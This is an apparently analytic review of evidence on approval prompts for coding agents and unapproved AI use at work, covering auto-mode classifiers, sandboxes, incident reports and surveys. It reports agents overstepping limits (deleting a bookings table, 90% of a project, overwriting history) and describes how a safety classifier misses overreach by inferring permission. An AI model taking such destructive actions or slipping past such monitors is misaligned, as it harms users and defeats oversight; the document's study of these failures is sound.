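*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In about 46% of turns, users let the agent finish and then objected to the result. Objecting afterwards works well enough if the agent has built an ugly bookings page, but it is too late if the agent has deleted the bookings table and the firm can't restore it.

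Users' objections also seem to be more about whether the software works than whether it is safe. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when people and agents wrote it together. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines added when the agent wrote virtually all the code, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared. The projects may have differed in other ways, and the scanner can flag safe code. These developers also knew that anyone could read their sessions, which may have made them more attentive than most.

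Logs can't show whether people who give agents more freedom compensate with other precautions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found no sign that they do. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards, and across many kinds of work they more often approved actions without close review. Overall, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%). Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

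This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users have simply found a better way to supervise. But the survey relies on self-reported habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

Hearing about other people's problems with agents didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

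### What went wrong in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of agents mishandling files from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to cause it, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed its work.

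They judged that user review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. At least six reports involved both, since the two counts add up to 111.

Other causes were more common. The software around the model, including its filters, sandboxes and permission rules, contributed to 218 reports, and mistakes by the model contributed to 168. A firm that responded only by making people approve actions more carefully would leave most of the identified causes in place, although careful reviewers might have stopped some of the damage.

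The 80 reports are not proof that automatic approval causes disasters. They make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. The near match is a coincidence, and it doesn't show that automatic approval is hardly more dangerous than answering prompts. The two figures aren't comparable, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, some describe no actual harm, and people who lose files don't always mention their settings.

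Individual reports can show how an inconvenient protection leads to harm. One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Critics of friction worry about a similar sequence in which the user switches to another tool, but this user stayed with Cursor.

At least some of the damage was permanent in 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover. In another 29%, the damage took substantial effort to repair, and in the remaining 31% it was easy to fix.

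### Isolation, access limits and undo

A firm can rely less on approval prompts if it limits the damage an agent can do. In Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent is technically able to do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. If the sandbox contains only a copy of the bookings database, the agent can run almost any command on it without risking a customer's booking.

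Sandboxing shifts the burden to whoever sets up the sandbox. Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. In 41 of the 290 file reports, the sandbox suited the work badly. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds that the developer needed, and others left the project's own files exposed. When a sandbox blocks a command, many tools ask whether to rerun it outside the sandbox, which brings the prompts back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that repeated requests like these push people to disable the sandbox entirely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sensibly advises fixing the sandbox boundary first if too many mundane actions need review.

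Access limits work better when they apply to the resource itself than to particular commands. An agent can delete a file in many ways, so a rule against one delete command leaves the others available. If the agent doesn't have permission to change the file, none of them will work. The same applies to credentials, such as the PocketOS token.

Another option is to let the agent act but keep its changes reversible. YoloFS, a filesystem built by the researchers behind the file reports, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It shows the agent what each command changed and lets the agent undo those changes. It prompts the user only about sensitive access, such as an attempt to read a password file, because nobody can undo a leak.

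One test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten and stopped to ask the user in the other. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes, but they stayed on hold so the user could still reject them. On 112 ordinary tasks, YoloFS reduced user interactions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the success rate was about the same.

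However, the test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. A user with thousands of changed lines to accept might review them no more carefully than they would a permission prompt. The three remaining tasks were the ones in which the damage looked like part of the job, so a person might accept it too. YoloFS also protects only files on the user's machine. It wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, where the agent sent its deletion request to an outside provider.

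Many actions may not need advance approval. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If a firm could identify those reliably, it could require approval for only about eight actions in every thousand. But an AI model made that estimate, often without seeing the wider system, and whether an action is reversible can depend on things outside the action itself, such as whether the data was backed up the night before.

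### A classifier in the user's place

Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier judge actions before they run, rather than trying to undo them afterward. According to Anthropic, a fast check first gives a yes or no, erring toward blocking, and a slower check then reasons about anything the first one blocked. Neither check receives the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. Reading files and editing them within the project require no check.

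The second step makes the system much less annoying but less safe. On real internal traffic, it cut the share of safe actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second step could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. An approval prompt would be most useful in these cases, provided that the user read it, because the user knows best what the request meant.

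When auto mode was new and optional, Anthropic wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It intended the mode mainly for people who were already skipping approval prompts. The case for making it the default depends on the further claim that few people approve carefully.

To support that claim with data from real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

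That is a large difference, but users chose their own modes. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes production changes yourself, so people working on live systems had good reason to keep manual approval. If they followed that advice, the manual group would contain more high-stakes sessions and have more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well. Or auto mode may have attracted bolder users with riskier projects, in which case the figures understate its benefit.

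The reported rates also cover only flagged sessions, so comparing total harm between the modes requires knowing how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1% of the manual sessions and 3% of the auto sessions, the reported rates would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 seriously harmful auto sessions. Auto mode would have more harmful sessions overall despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. If the systems flagged 1% of both, auto mode would have 24 harmful sessions and manual mode 63. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, and the sample includes only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

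The grading could also be biased in auto mode's favor. The classifier typically errs by inferring permission that the user never gave. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record some of the classifier's misses as harm that the user requested, and the 2.4% will exclude them.

A fairer comparison became possible on August 14, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on some plans but left it optional for large business customers. Comparing the change in serious harm between the two groups, across all sessions, would remove much of the effect of personal choice. Anthropic also had outside testers try to get harmful actions past auto mode, which stopped the great majority of these actions.

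The figures on productivity have the same weakness as the figures on harm. Anthropic says that at business customers that adopted auto mode, the developers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. If approval prompts caused that whole gap, they would be slowing developers considerably, but enthusiastic developers probably adopt new modes first and may already have been producing more. Pull requests also vary greatly in value, and some are worth nothing.

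### Redesigning the prompts

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people fall into these same habits of approving without thinking because agents give them too much material, too fast, in a form that suits the agent. As a different remedy, it proposes designing oversight around what people can attend to.

Some of the proposals deliberately slow the user down before a consequential step. The user might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval rests on. Others change what the user sees, for example by having the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge them as a whole. Employers would also have to give reviewers breaks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid asking people to approve work they benefit from. A reviewer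 who misses planted errors might get a rest or more training.

One argument against simply removing prompts concerns the user's skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Auto mode can create that situation. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may not have looked at the session for an hour, and the agent has repeatedly tried actions the classifier considers dangerous.

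The paper draws on decades of research into automation but doesn't test its proposals on people supervising agents. It acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that measuring how long reviewers take is a form of workplace surveillance. A developer who already finds prompts tiresome may also respond to a compulsory question by turning on bypass mode, so a firm would probably have to disable that mode first.

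More informative prompts can work, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent about 33 seconds on each prompt of the most effective kind. Anthropic says that prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, while ten would take less than six minutes. More informative prompts are therefore realistic only after something else has greatly reduced the number of prompts.

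The two camps partly agree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends limits on what agents may do alone, and automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment. They still disagree about when to involve a person. Auto mode mostly involves one when the classifier has blocked an action and the agent can't find another way to proceed. Its critics would involve one whenever the stakes are high, even if no automated check has flagged a problem. This would give people a chance to catch cases where the classifier wrongly treats an action as permitted.

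Developers seem willing to accept some of that friction. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. When asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, 59% of those who gave classifiable answers mentioned limits on the agent, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them. One wanted to decide what the agent could reach "without having to supervise every action". Such a developer would probably welcome a prompt before the agent changed the live bookings table, but not the 50 earlier prompts.

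## Surveys and interviews on unapproved AI at work

Vendors' logs can't show what happens when a developer gives up on an approved agent and opens a private account elsewhere, so researchers have to survey or interview developers.

### Interviews at 27 infrastructure operators

The most detailed interview study is *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 operators of energy, water and communications networks. These organizations are subject to strict security laws and adopt AI cautiously, so unapproved use should be rare there if strict rules prevented it.

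Unapproved AI use was common at 26 of the 27 organizations. One interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did it. Users included office staff, developers, managers and system administrators. The remaining organization had blocked unapproved AI tools early in ChatGPT's rise, and its interviewee attributed the difference to the block. That organization may have no unapproved use, but a block on company systems doesn't stop employees from using AI on their own phones.

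The researchers identified seven drivers: the time AI saves, easy access to public tools, enthusiasm from executives, outdated internal systems, unclear rules about approved technology, poor understanding of AI, and slow planning and approval cycles. The last is the closest to approval friction. One interviewee said that an organization with five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology". Another blamed the price of an approved tool, which a faster approval process would not fix.

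Friction also can't explain why much of this use began. At several organizations, staff were already using ChatGPT when their employers introduced the first policies and approved tools, so they weren't avoiding an approval process. Slow approval may explain why the habit lasted. Some employers tolerated the use of public tools as a stopgap, including one that expected to block them only after supplying its own.

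Interviewees thought that approved tools, most often Microsoft Copilot, reduced unapproved use, but unapproved use continued alongside them. People kept using public tools where the approved one lacked a function or was hard to get.

### The shadow agents nobody reported

None of the interviewees knew of any shadow agents, meaning agents used without approval. "It's just chat," one said. If they were right, approval requirements had not yet had the feared effect of driving staff to shadow agents at these organizations by early 2026.

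Senior managers aren't well placed to know, though. Their organizations mostly found unapproved AI with monitoring software that flags visits to public AI services and uploads of sensitive data. Such software can catch an employee who pastes a report into ChatGPT, but shadow agents are harder to detect. The people best able to build an agent are also among the hardest to supervise. One interviewee said that administrators "can install anything". Another described staff who built their own systems for searching documents with a language model. Management discovered these systems only when the staff wanted to share them, and might never discover an agent whose owner kept it private.

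Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies that concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT, the older practice of using any technology without the IT department's approval. An executive at a regulated utility may also prefer not to tell a government researcher about an unapproved agent.

But these executives spoke freely about unapproved chatbots, and one admitted using AI without approval to prepare a technical report. They probably would have mentioned shadow agents if they had known of many. Such agents were therefore probably much rarer than unapproved chatbots at these organizations. This may not be true of software companies, which employ far more people who could build an agent.

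### What the large surveys count

In the largest survey, a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of about 48,000 people, 58% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, according to Canale and Soulis. Free public tools (70%) were more common than tools provided by the employer (42%), and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI.

Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026. Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked* reports the results. Three smaller surveys come from companies with products to sell:

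- Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) covers 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives in seven countries. Okta sells software that controls who, and which agents, can access company systems.
- Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, presents PagerDuty's survey of 1,250 office workers at large companies, none of them in IT or technology roles. PagerDuty sells software for running IT operations.
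- Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools for healthcare, surveyed 518 health professionals.

Their headline figures run from 17% to 88%.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | Health professionals who had used an unauthorized AI tool | 17% |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies | 44% |
| Okta | Workers who had ever used an AI tool without explicit approval from IT or security | 52% |
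| PagerDuty, in Janke | Office workers who had used AI when they believed policy didn't permit it | 66% |
| Gartner | Employees with company AI who also used personal AI tools for work | 88% |

Much of this spread comes from differing definitions. Gartner's 88% may include people whose employers allow personal tools, so it isn't a measure of shadow AI. It also covers only people with company AI, who may be keener users than those without it. It does show that people rarely give up their own tools when their employer supplies one.

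Okta surveyed only people who had worked with AI in the previous three months. Its 52% figure includes anyone who had tried an unapproved tool once, and could include workers whose manager had approved the tool but whose IT department had not. Only 24% said they used unapproved tools regularly. The Melbourne figure also covers another kind of rule-breaking, such as putting confidential data into an approved tool.

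PagerDuty's question is the best of these for finding people who knowingly broke a rule, and the figure was still high, at 66%. But Janke describes the 66% first as a share of office professionals and then as a share of those who had used AI. If the second description is right, the share of all office professionals is smaller.

Headlines can broaden a definition further. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* adds the 17% in the Wolters Kluwer survey who had used such a tool to the 40% who had only come across one. That total is more than three times the share who had used one.

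Answers to the same question also vary by country. Okta found unapproved use among 67% of American, 32% of German and 31% of French workers. If the workers were distributed across countries in the same proportions as the whole sample, only about 50 each came from France and Germany, so those two figures are rough. The gap with the United States is still wide enough to cast doubt on any single worldwide percentage.

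Companies that sell controls benefit from a high figure for unapproved AI use. Okta's report recommends its own tool for finding shadow agents, and Janke steers readers toward "proven platforms that offer governance and automation". KPMG publishes advice for companies on managing shadow AI. This incentive doesn't make their numbers false. Wolters Kluwer, which also wants employers to buy approved tools, reported the lowest figure in the table. But the incentive is a good reason to read the survey question before quoting the percentage.

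Employers may notice more unapproved AI use than security vendors suggest. In PagerDuty's survey, 53% of the people who had used AI outside company policy said they had received informal feedback, and 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. Those shares seem very high if employers can't see what their staff are doing, though some respondents may have counted a reminder sent to everyone.

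### Surveys that mention agents

Okta reports that 68% of workers used AI agents, but its examples of agents include Microsoft Copilot, which many people use as a chatbot. Its question about approval covered any "AI tool", and 52% had used an unapproved one. The share of workers who used unapproved agents can't be calculated from these two figures, because a worker's agent might be the company's own Copilot and the unapproved tool a free chatbot.

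The same survey supports the suspicion that executives miss some unapproved AI use. 90% of the executives were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools, although about half the workers had used one without approval. The executives and workers didn't necessarily come from the same companies, so some of that confidence may be justified.

Inspecting computers doesn't rely on what people will admit. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that connects an agent to tools or data. The vendor found some of these programs missing from companies' central inventories. But an approved agent can use an unlisted server, so the measurements show that inventories are incomplete, not how many agents lack approval. None of these sources gives a usable estimate of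 how common shadow agents are.

### The reasons people give

Okta asked people why they had used unapproved tools, and let them give more than one reason:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Using their own account was easier | 80% |
| Their team already used the tool and considered it normal | 78% |
| The approval process was too slow or difficult | 57% |
| Approved tools didn't meet their needs | 49% |
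| They didn't know they needed approval | 6% |

The 57% figure is the most direct survey evidence for the third link, from approval friction to unapproved use. It covers only the 52% of surveyed workers who had used an unapproved tool, so it amounts to about 30% of all the workers surveyed.

Slow approval is also a convenient excuse. People who select it as a reason may never have applied for approval, and may know the process only by reputation. Their answer also doesn't show what they would have done if approval had taken a day, since a personal account would still have been easier to use and their team would still have considered using one normal. A better survey would ask respondents for their main reason and whether they had requested approval before going ahead without it.

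The 6% seems to conflict with what Canale and Soulis suppose, which is that the typical owner of a shadow agent often doesn't know a policy exists. But 57% of all the workers in Okta's survey said their employer's AI policies were unclear, hard to find or nonexistent. The 6% and the 57% can both be true if people know they are supposed to ask someone but don't know whom. In that case, clearer instructions might help as much as fewer approvals.

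Speed was again the most common reason in the Wolters Kluwer survey. EMARKETER reports that 50% of those who had used unapproved products wanted a faster workflow, and that about a third said their employer had no approved tool or one that lacked the functions they wanted. A missing tool might be waiting for approval, which would count as approval friction, or the hospital might have decided not to buy it, which would not.

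PagerDuty's survey also asked about hiding AI use. A third of the people who used AI for work said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% because of restrictive policies or fear of what colleagues would think. These answers explain why people hide their use, not why they started using AI. Of those who used AI for work, 89% had first used it at home, so workplace approval processes could not have caused many of them to start.

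Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*, surveyed 340 full-time employees online. People whose employers provided inadequate AI were more frustrated with it but less afraid of missing out. Perhaps employees worry less about falling behind their colleagues when those colleagues also lack good AI. The two emotions affected unapproved use differently, so we can't assume that a frustrated employee will start using a private account. Because the survey was conducted at one point in time, it also can't rule out that people tried a better tool privately first and then became frustrated with the company's.

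### Shadow security

Employees who bypass official security measures often improvise their own. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) calls these improvised measures shadow security. The paper analyzes interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain, conducted long before AI agents were used at work.

The interviewers asked about security policies in general and didn't press anyone to admit to breaking rules. Even so, 53 people said that security measures had blocked their work, and 43 said they had used unofficial methods in response. One learned to ask senders to change a file's extension so it would get past the company's filters. Following the rules slowed down 47 people, and 38 made their own arrangements because IT support was slow or access took too long to set up.

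Thirteen people described using a colleague's login while someone waited for access. In one case, a new team member got his own access after about four months, when he was about to leave. This closely resembles waiting for clearance to use an agent. These accounts support the third link better than a ticked box on a survey does, because the interviewees described a particular delay and what they did about it. However, they borrowed access to the company's own systems and didn't take the work to an outside service.

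Of these 118 people, 108 said they actively protected the information they handled. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them from it afterward. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that employees may not understand the risks, so such measures can give them a false sense of security. Deleted files, for instance, can often be recovered.

A developer with a shadow agent might similarly remove customers' names from a copy of the bookings table before letting the agent read it. That would make a leak less harmful, so unapproved use could be safer than an outsider would assume. It could still be less safe than the developer thinks, because removing names wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the live table if the developer's login allowed it, and the security team couldn't check a precaution it didn't know about.

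Many employees got their understanding of the rules from their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight people said the company had ignored security problems they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend using workarounds to identify rules that don't fit the work, and redesigning those rules with the people who have to follow them.

### The 89% claim

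The usual advice to employers is to supply a good approved tool. There is no traceable source for the claim, often repeated with this advice, that doing so reduces unauthorized use by 89%.

Vectra AI's *Shadow AI explained*, a security vendor's guide, attributes the figure to one unnamed healthcare system, where clinicians supposedly also saved 32 minutes a day. The guide credits Healthcare Brew (2026), a trade publication. But Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026), which mainly discusses the Wolters Kluwer survey, contains neither number and doesn't mention such a healthcare system. Vectra AI may have meant another article.

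Other accounts differ on where the figure came from. An opinion piece in TechRadar also describes one healthcare system but names no source. *Shadow AI Is Not a Policy Problem, It Is a Strategy Signal* (del Águila) credits Microsoft research presented at the RSAC security conference in 2026 and applies the figure to organizations in general. By June, *Healthtech CISOs* (Feinberg, 2026) was applying it to "healthcare organizations" rather than to one healthcare system. None of these accounts gives the number of employees, the period, or how unauthorized use was counted.

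Even if the 89% drop in unauthorized use is real, it wouldn't necessarily show that people had abandoned other tools. According to TechRadar, the healthcare system replaced a ban with approved tools. If 100 clinicians had been using a chatbot against the rules, and the hospital then bought licenses for the same chatbot for 89 of them, unauthorized use would fall by 89% without anyone changing what they did. The licenses might still have improved data protection.

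A few better-documented figures support the same conclusion, though they also have problems. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* describes an anonymous customer over 30 days. Aona also blocked unapproved tools there, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the approved one. Aona's software includes a browser extension, which wouldn't detect prompts from an employee who moved to a personal phone.

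Cognetryx, another vendor, cites data from the security company Netskope showing that the use of personal AI accounts at work in healthcare fell from 82% to 32% in a year, as managed tools arrived. If those are shares of AI users, the number of people with personal accounts may not have fallen. For example, if 82 of 100 AI users had personal accounts at the start and 156 new users then joined on managed accounts, the same 82 people would make up 32% of the total.

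*Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports a smaller difference, with front-line staff 30% less likely to use shadow AI weekly where AI governance was mature. Hospitals with mature governance probably differ in other ways too. Supplying approved tools is still sensible advice, and the Australian interviewees agreed with it from experience. The size of the benefit is unknown, but Gartner's 88% makes a nine-tenths drop hard to believe as a general rule.

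### What unapproved use costs

IBM's annual studies of data breaches provide the most quoted estimates of harm from shadow AI. The 2025 edition's figure of $670,000 is often quoted as the amount that shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach. Vectra AI explains that the figure compares average costs among breached organizations, which were $4.63 million for those with high levels of shadow AI and $670,000 less for those with little or none.

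The gap is smaller when the $4.63 million is compared with the average for all breaches, $4.44 million. VentureBeat (2025) makes this comparison and calls the difference nearly 16%, but it is about 4%, or $190,000. BigID (2025) gives a similarly small gap for each stolen customer record, $166 in incidents involving shadow AI and $160 overall.

The newest edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43%, and the average cost of those breaches also rose.

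Every organization in the sample had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. If almost every large employer has some shadow AI, as in Australia, investigators could find it in 43% of incidents even if it had caused none of them. The doubling may mean that unapproved tools are doing more damage, that more people use them, or that investigators have started looking for them.

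The cost gap has a similar weakness. An organization that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also have poor backups, loose access rights and slow detection, any of which could make a breach more expensive. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) states that covert use of shadow AI is "driving up breach costs", which may be right, but comparing different organizations doesn't establish it. IBM also sells security and AI governance products.

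Vectra AI also concludes that a governance program costing less than $670,000 a year "pays for itself against a single breach". This holds only if the program removes the whole gap and the firm has a breach. If a firm has a one-in-ten chance of a breach each year, the expected saving is $67,000 a year. A program that also prevented breaches would save more, but IBM's figures don't show how many it would prevent.

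The harm described in the Australian interviews was less alarming. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft submissions to regulators. At least one organization had a privacy breach involving personal information in code, and another recorded more than 1,300 alerts about possible data leaks in a month. But nobody reported a catastrophe, and one interviewee called the incidents "real benign stuff". The researchers think some managers were too relaxed, because they judged severity by whether customer data had leaked. An engineering drawing of a water network contains no customer data but could help an attacker, perhaps years later.

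These findings all concern information people gave to AI tools. An unapproved agent could also delete a database or take down a service, and IBM's figures on data breaches provide little information about that kind of damage. In Okta's survey, 58% of executives reported an AI-related security incident or close call in the past year, but Okta doesn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

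## Natural experiments: what people do when a tool is restricted

In a natural experiment, researchers can compare people who lost a tool with similar people who kept it. This gives better evidence of what people would have done under different rules than surveys about why they use unapproved AI.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked users in Italy until April 28, while programmers in neighboring countries kept their access.

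Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the public work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the code-hosting site GitHub. They measured how much activity in Italy changed after its ChatGPT ban, then subtracted the change in the other two countries to remove anything that affected all three equally. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days. Over the next three working days, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

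The drop of about half is small in absolute numbers. Roughly 960 of these programmers were Italian, and only about 2.4% of all the programmers published a release on a typical day, so halving that rate meant about 12 fewer Italians published a release each day. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that Italians had lost time finding a way around the ban and had then gone back to work. As evidence, they used Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a computer appear to be in another country. They used data from other EU countries to estimate the level of Italian searches without the ban. The actual search measure was 52.2 percentage points above that estimate on the first working day, and 20.6 points above it on average over the working week.

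Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that searches don't prove evasion. Someone who looks up VPNs may never install one, or may want one for another purpose. Google scales a country's interest in a topic against that country's own peak, so a rise of 20.6 points doesn't mean that a fifth of Italians looked for a VPN. Evasion could also continue after searches fall, because people who have installed a VPN have little reason to search again.

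Data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, are closer to actual behavior. The number of Italians using its hard-to-detect entry points rose about 9% that week, but ordinary Tor use barely changed. These data don't show whether people used Tor to reach ChatGPT.

### Three papers, three results

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced their first analysis with one of more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. This time they found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, although Italian programmers resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to its mistakes.

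Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Italian output fell by 8.7% in the first week of the ban and by 6.4% over all four weeks. Novices' output fell the most, while more experienced programmers' output did not change significantly.

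| Paper | Period compared | Overall result | Less experienced programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Two working days before and after | Releases down by about half among those with an organization | No significant fall in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four working days before and after | No significant change in output | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days |
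| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | Eight weeks before, four weeks of ban | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that the 2024 paper covered too short a period to detect the damage. But their own largest drop came in the first week, which the 2024 paper also covers, so the short period can't be the whole explanation. The papers also measure output differently. The 2024 paper mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each programmer did. Quoting any one of these figures as the effect of the ban would be unwise.

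None of the papers has data on whether individual programmers used a VPN. Bonabi and colleagues assume that few had time to adopt one in the first week, but search interest peaked on the first working day, which casts doubt on that assumption. Their weekly estimates are also inconclusive. Output was down by 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second and 0.7% in the third, which is consistent with people gradually getting around the ban, but it was down by 7.4% again in the fourth.

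If novices did lose 15% of their output for a month, many of them probably didn't find an easy way back to ChatGPT. Some people in Italy looked for a way around the ban almost immediately, but an unknown number worked without the tool. The ban therefore only partly supports the third link.

### Why a ban differs from a queue

People waiting for approval have a reason to be patient, because they may eventually get the tool. Italians had no approval to apply for and didn't know when the ban would end. They also lost a tool they already used, and people may resist that more strongly than a delay in getting a new one.

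The personal risk was also different. The authority aimed its order at OpenAI, so an Italian who used a VPN at home wasn't necessarily breaking an employer's rule, whereas an employee who uses a shadow agent may be risking their job. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organizations prohibit VPNs on their own devices, which would have confined much of the evasion to private computers and home networks.

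These differences suggest that evasion should be more common under a national ban than under an approval queue. But an employer's queue can be easier to avoid, because the employee may need only a personal account and no VPN. The Italian studies also concern a chatbot, and asking a chatbot for help with a slow query is a much smaller step than secretly connecting an agent to the live bookings database.

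### Bankers on their own phones

Messaging at American banks is a closer example of employees breaking their employer's rules, although it isn't a natural experiment because no comparison group had looser rules. Securities firms must keep records of their business communications. The SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, found that employees at 16 firms, including supervisors and senior executives, had routinely discussed business by text message on personal devices from January 2018 through September 2021.

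The firms admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion, with eight of them, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, paying $125 million each. On the same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, imposed more than $710 million in fines, according to Reed Smith's *SEC and CFTC Charge Several Firms with Recordkeeping Failures* (2022). An earlier case, in December 2021, had brought over $200 million in fines for the same kind of conduct, according to Katten's *What's Up With WhatsApp*. About a year after the large settlements, the SEC fined ten more firms a total of $79 million. Mondaq's *SEC Charges Ten Firms with Recordkeeping Failures and Fines Totaling $79 Million* reports that investigators again found the practice at almost all levels of seniority.

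The case shows that people can break a rule openly and for years, even in a heavily regulated industry. It is weaker evidence about friction, because the SEC's announcement doesn't explain why people texted. Their clients may have preferred it, or some employees may have wanted to avoid leaving a record. Supervisors were involved, as they were with the no-smoking rule in Gouldner's factory.

The main loss was the record of these conversations, because the firms hadn't kept most of the messages. The SEC says this likely deprived it of messages in various investigations. Its announcement doesn't claim that the texting lost any client money. Reed Smith recounts that the SEC's enforcement director had warned that such messages might contain evidence of wrongdoing, but the messages that no longer exist can't be checked. Some survived on personal phones, and the firms collected them from a sample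 of staff.

The fourth link could therefore hold even if unapproved agents make no more mistakes than approved ones. Suppose an approved agent at one firm and an unapproved agent at another each delete a bookings table. Customers lose the same bookings, but the first firm can read the agent's log, find the token that allowed the deletion and revoke it. At the second firm, the developer who used the agent may be the only person who knows it was involved, and has a good reason to keep quiet. That firm may restore the table without revoking the token, so the next agent could use it too.

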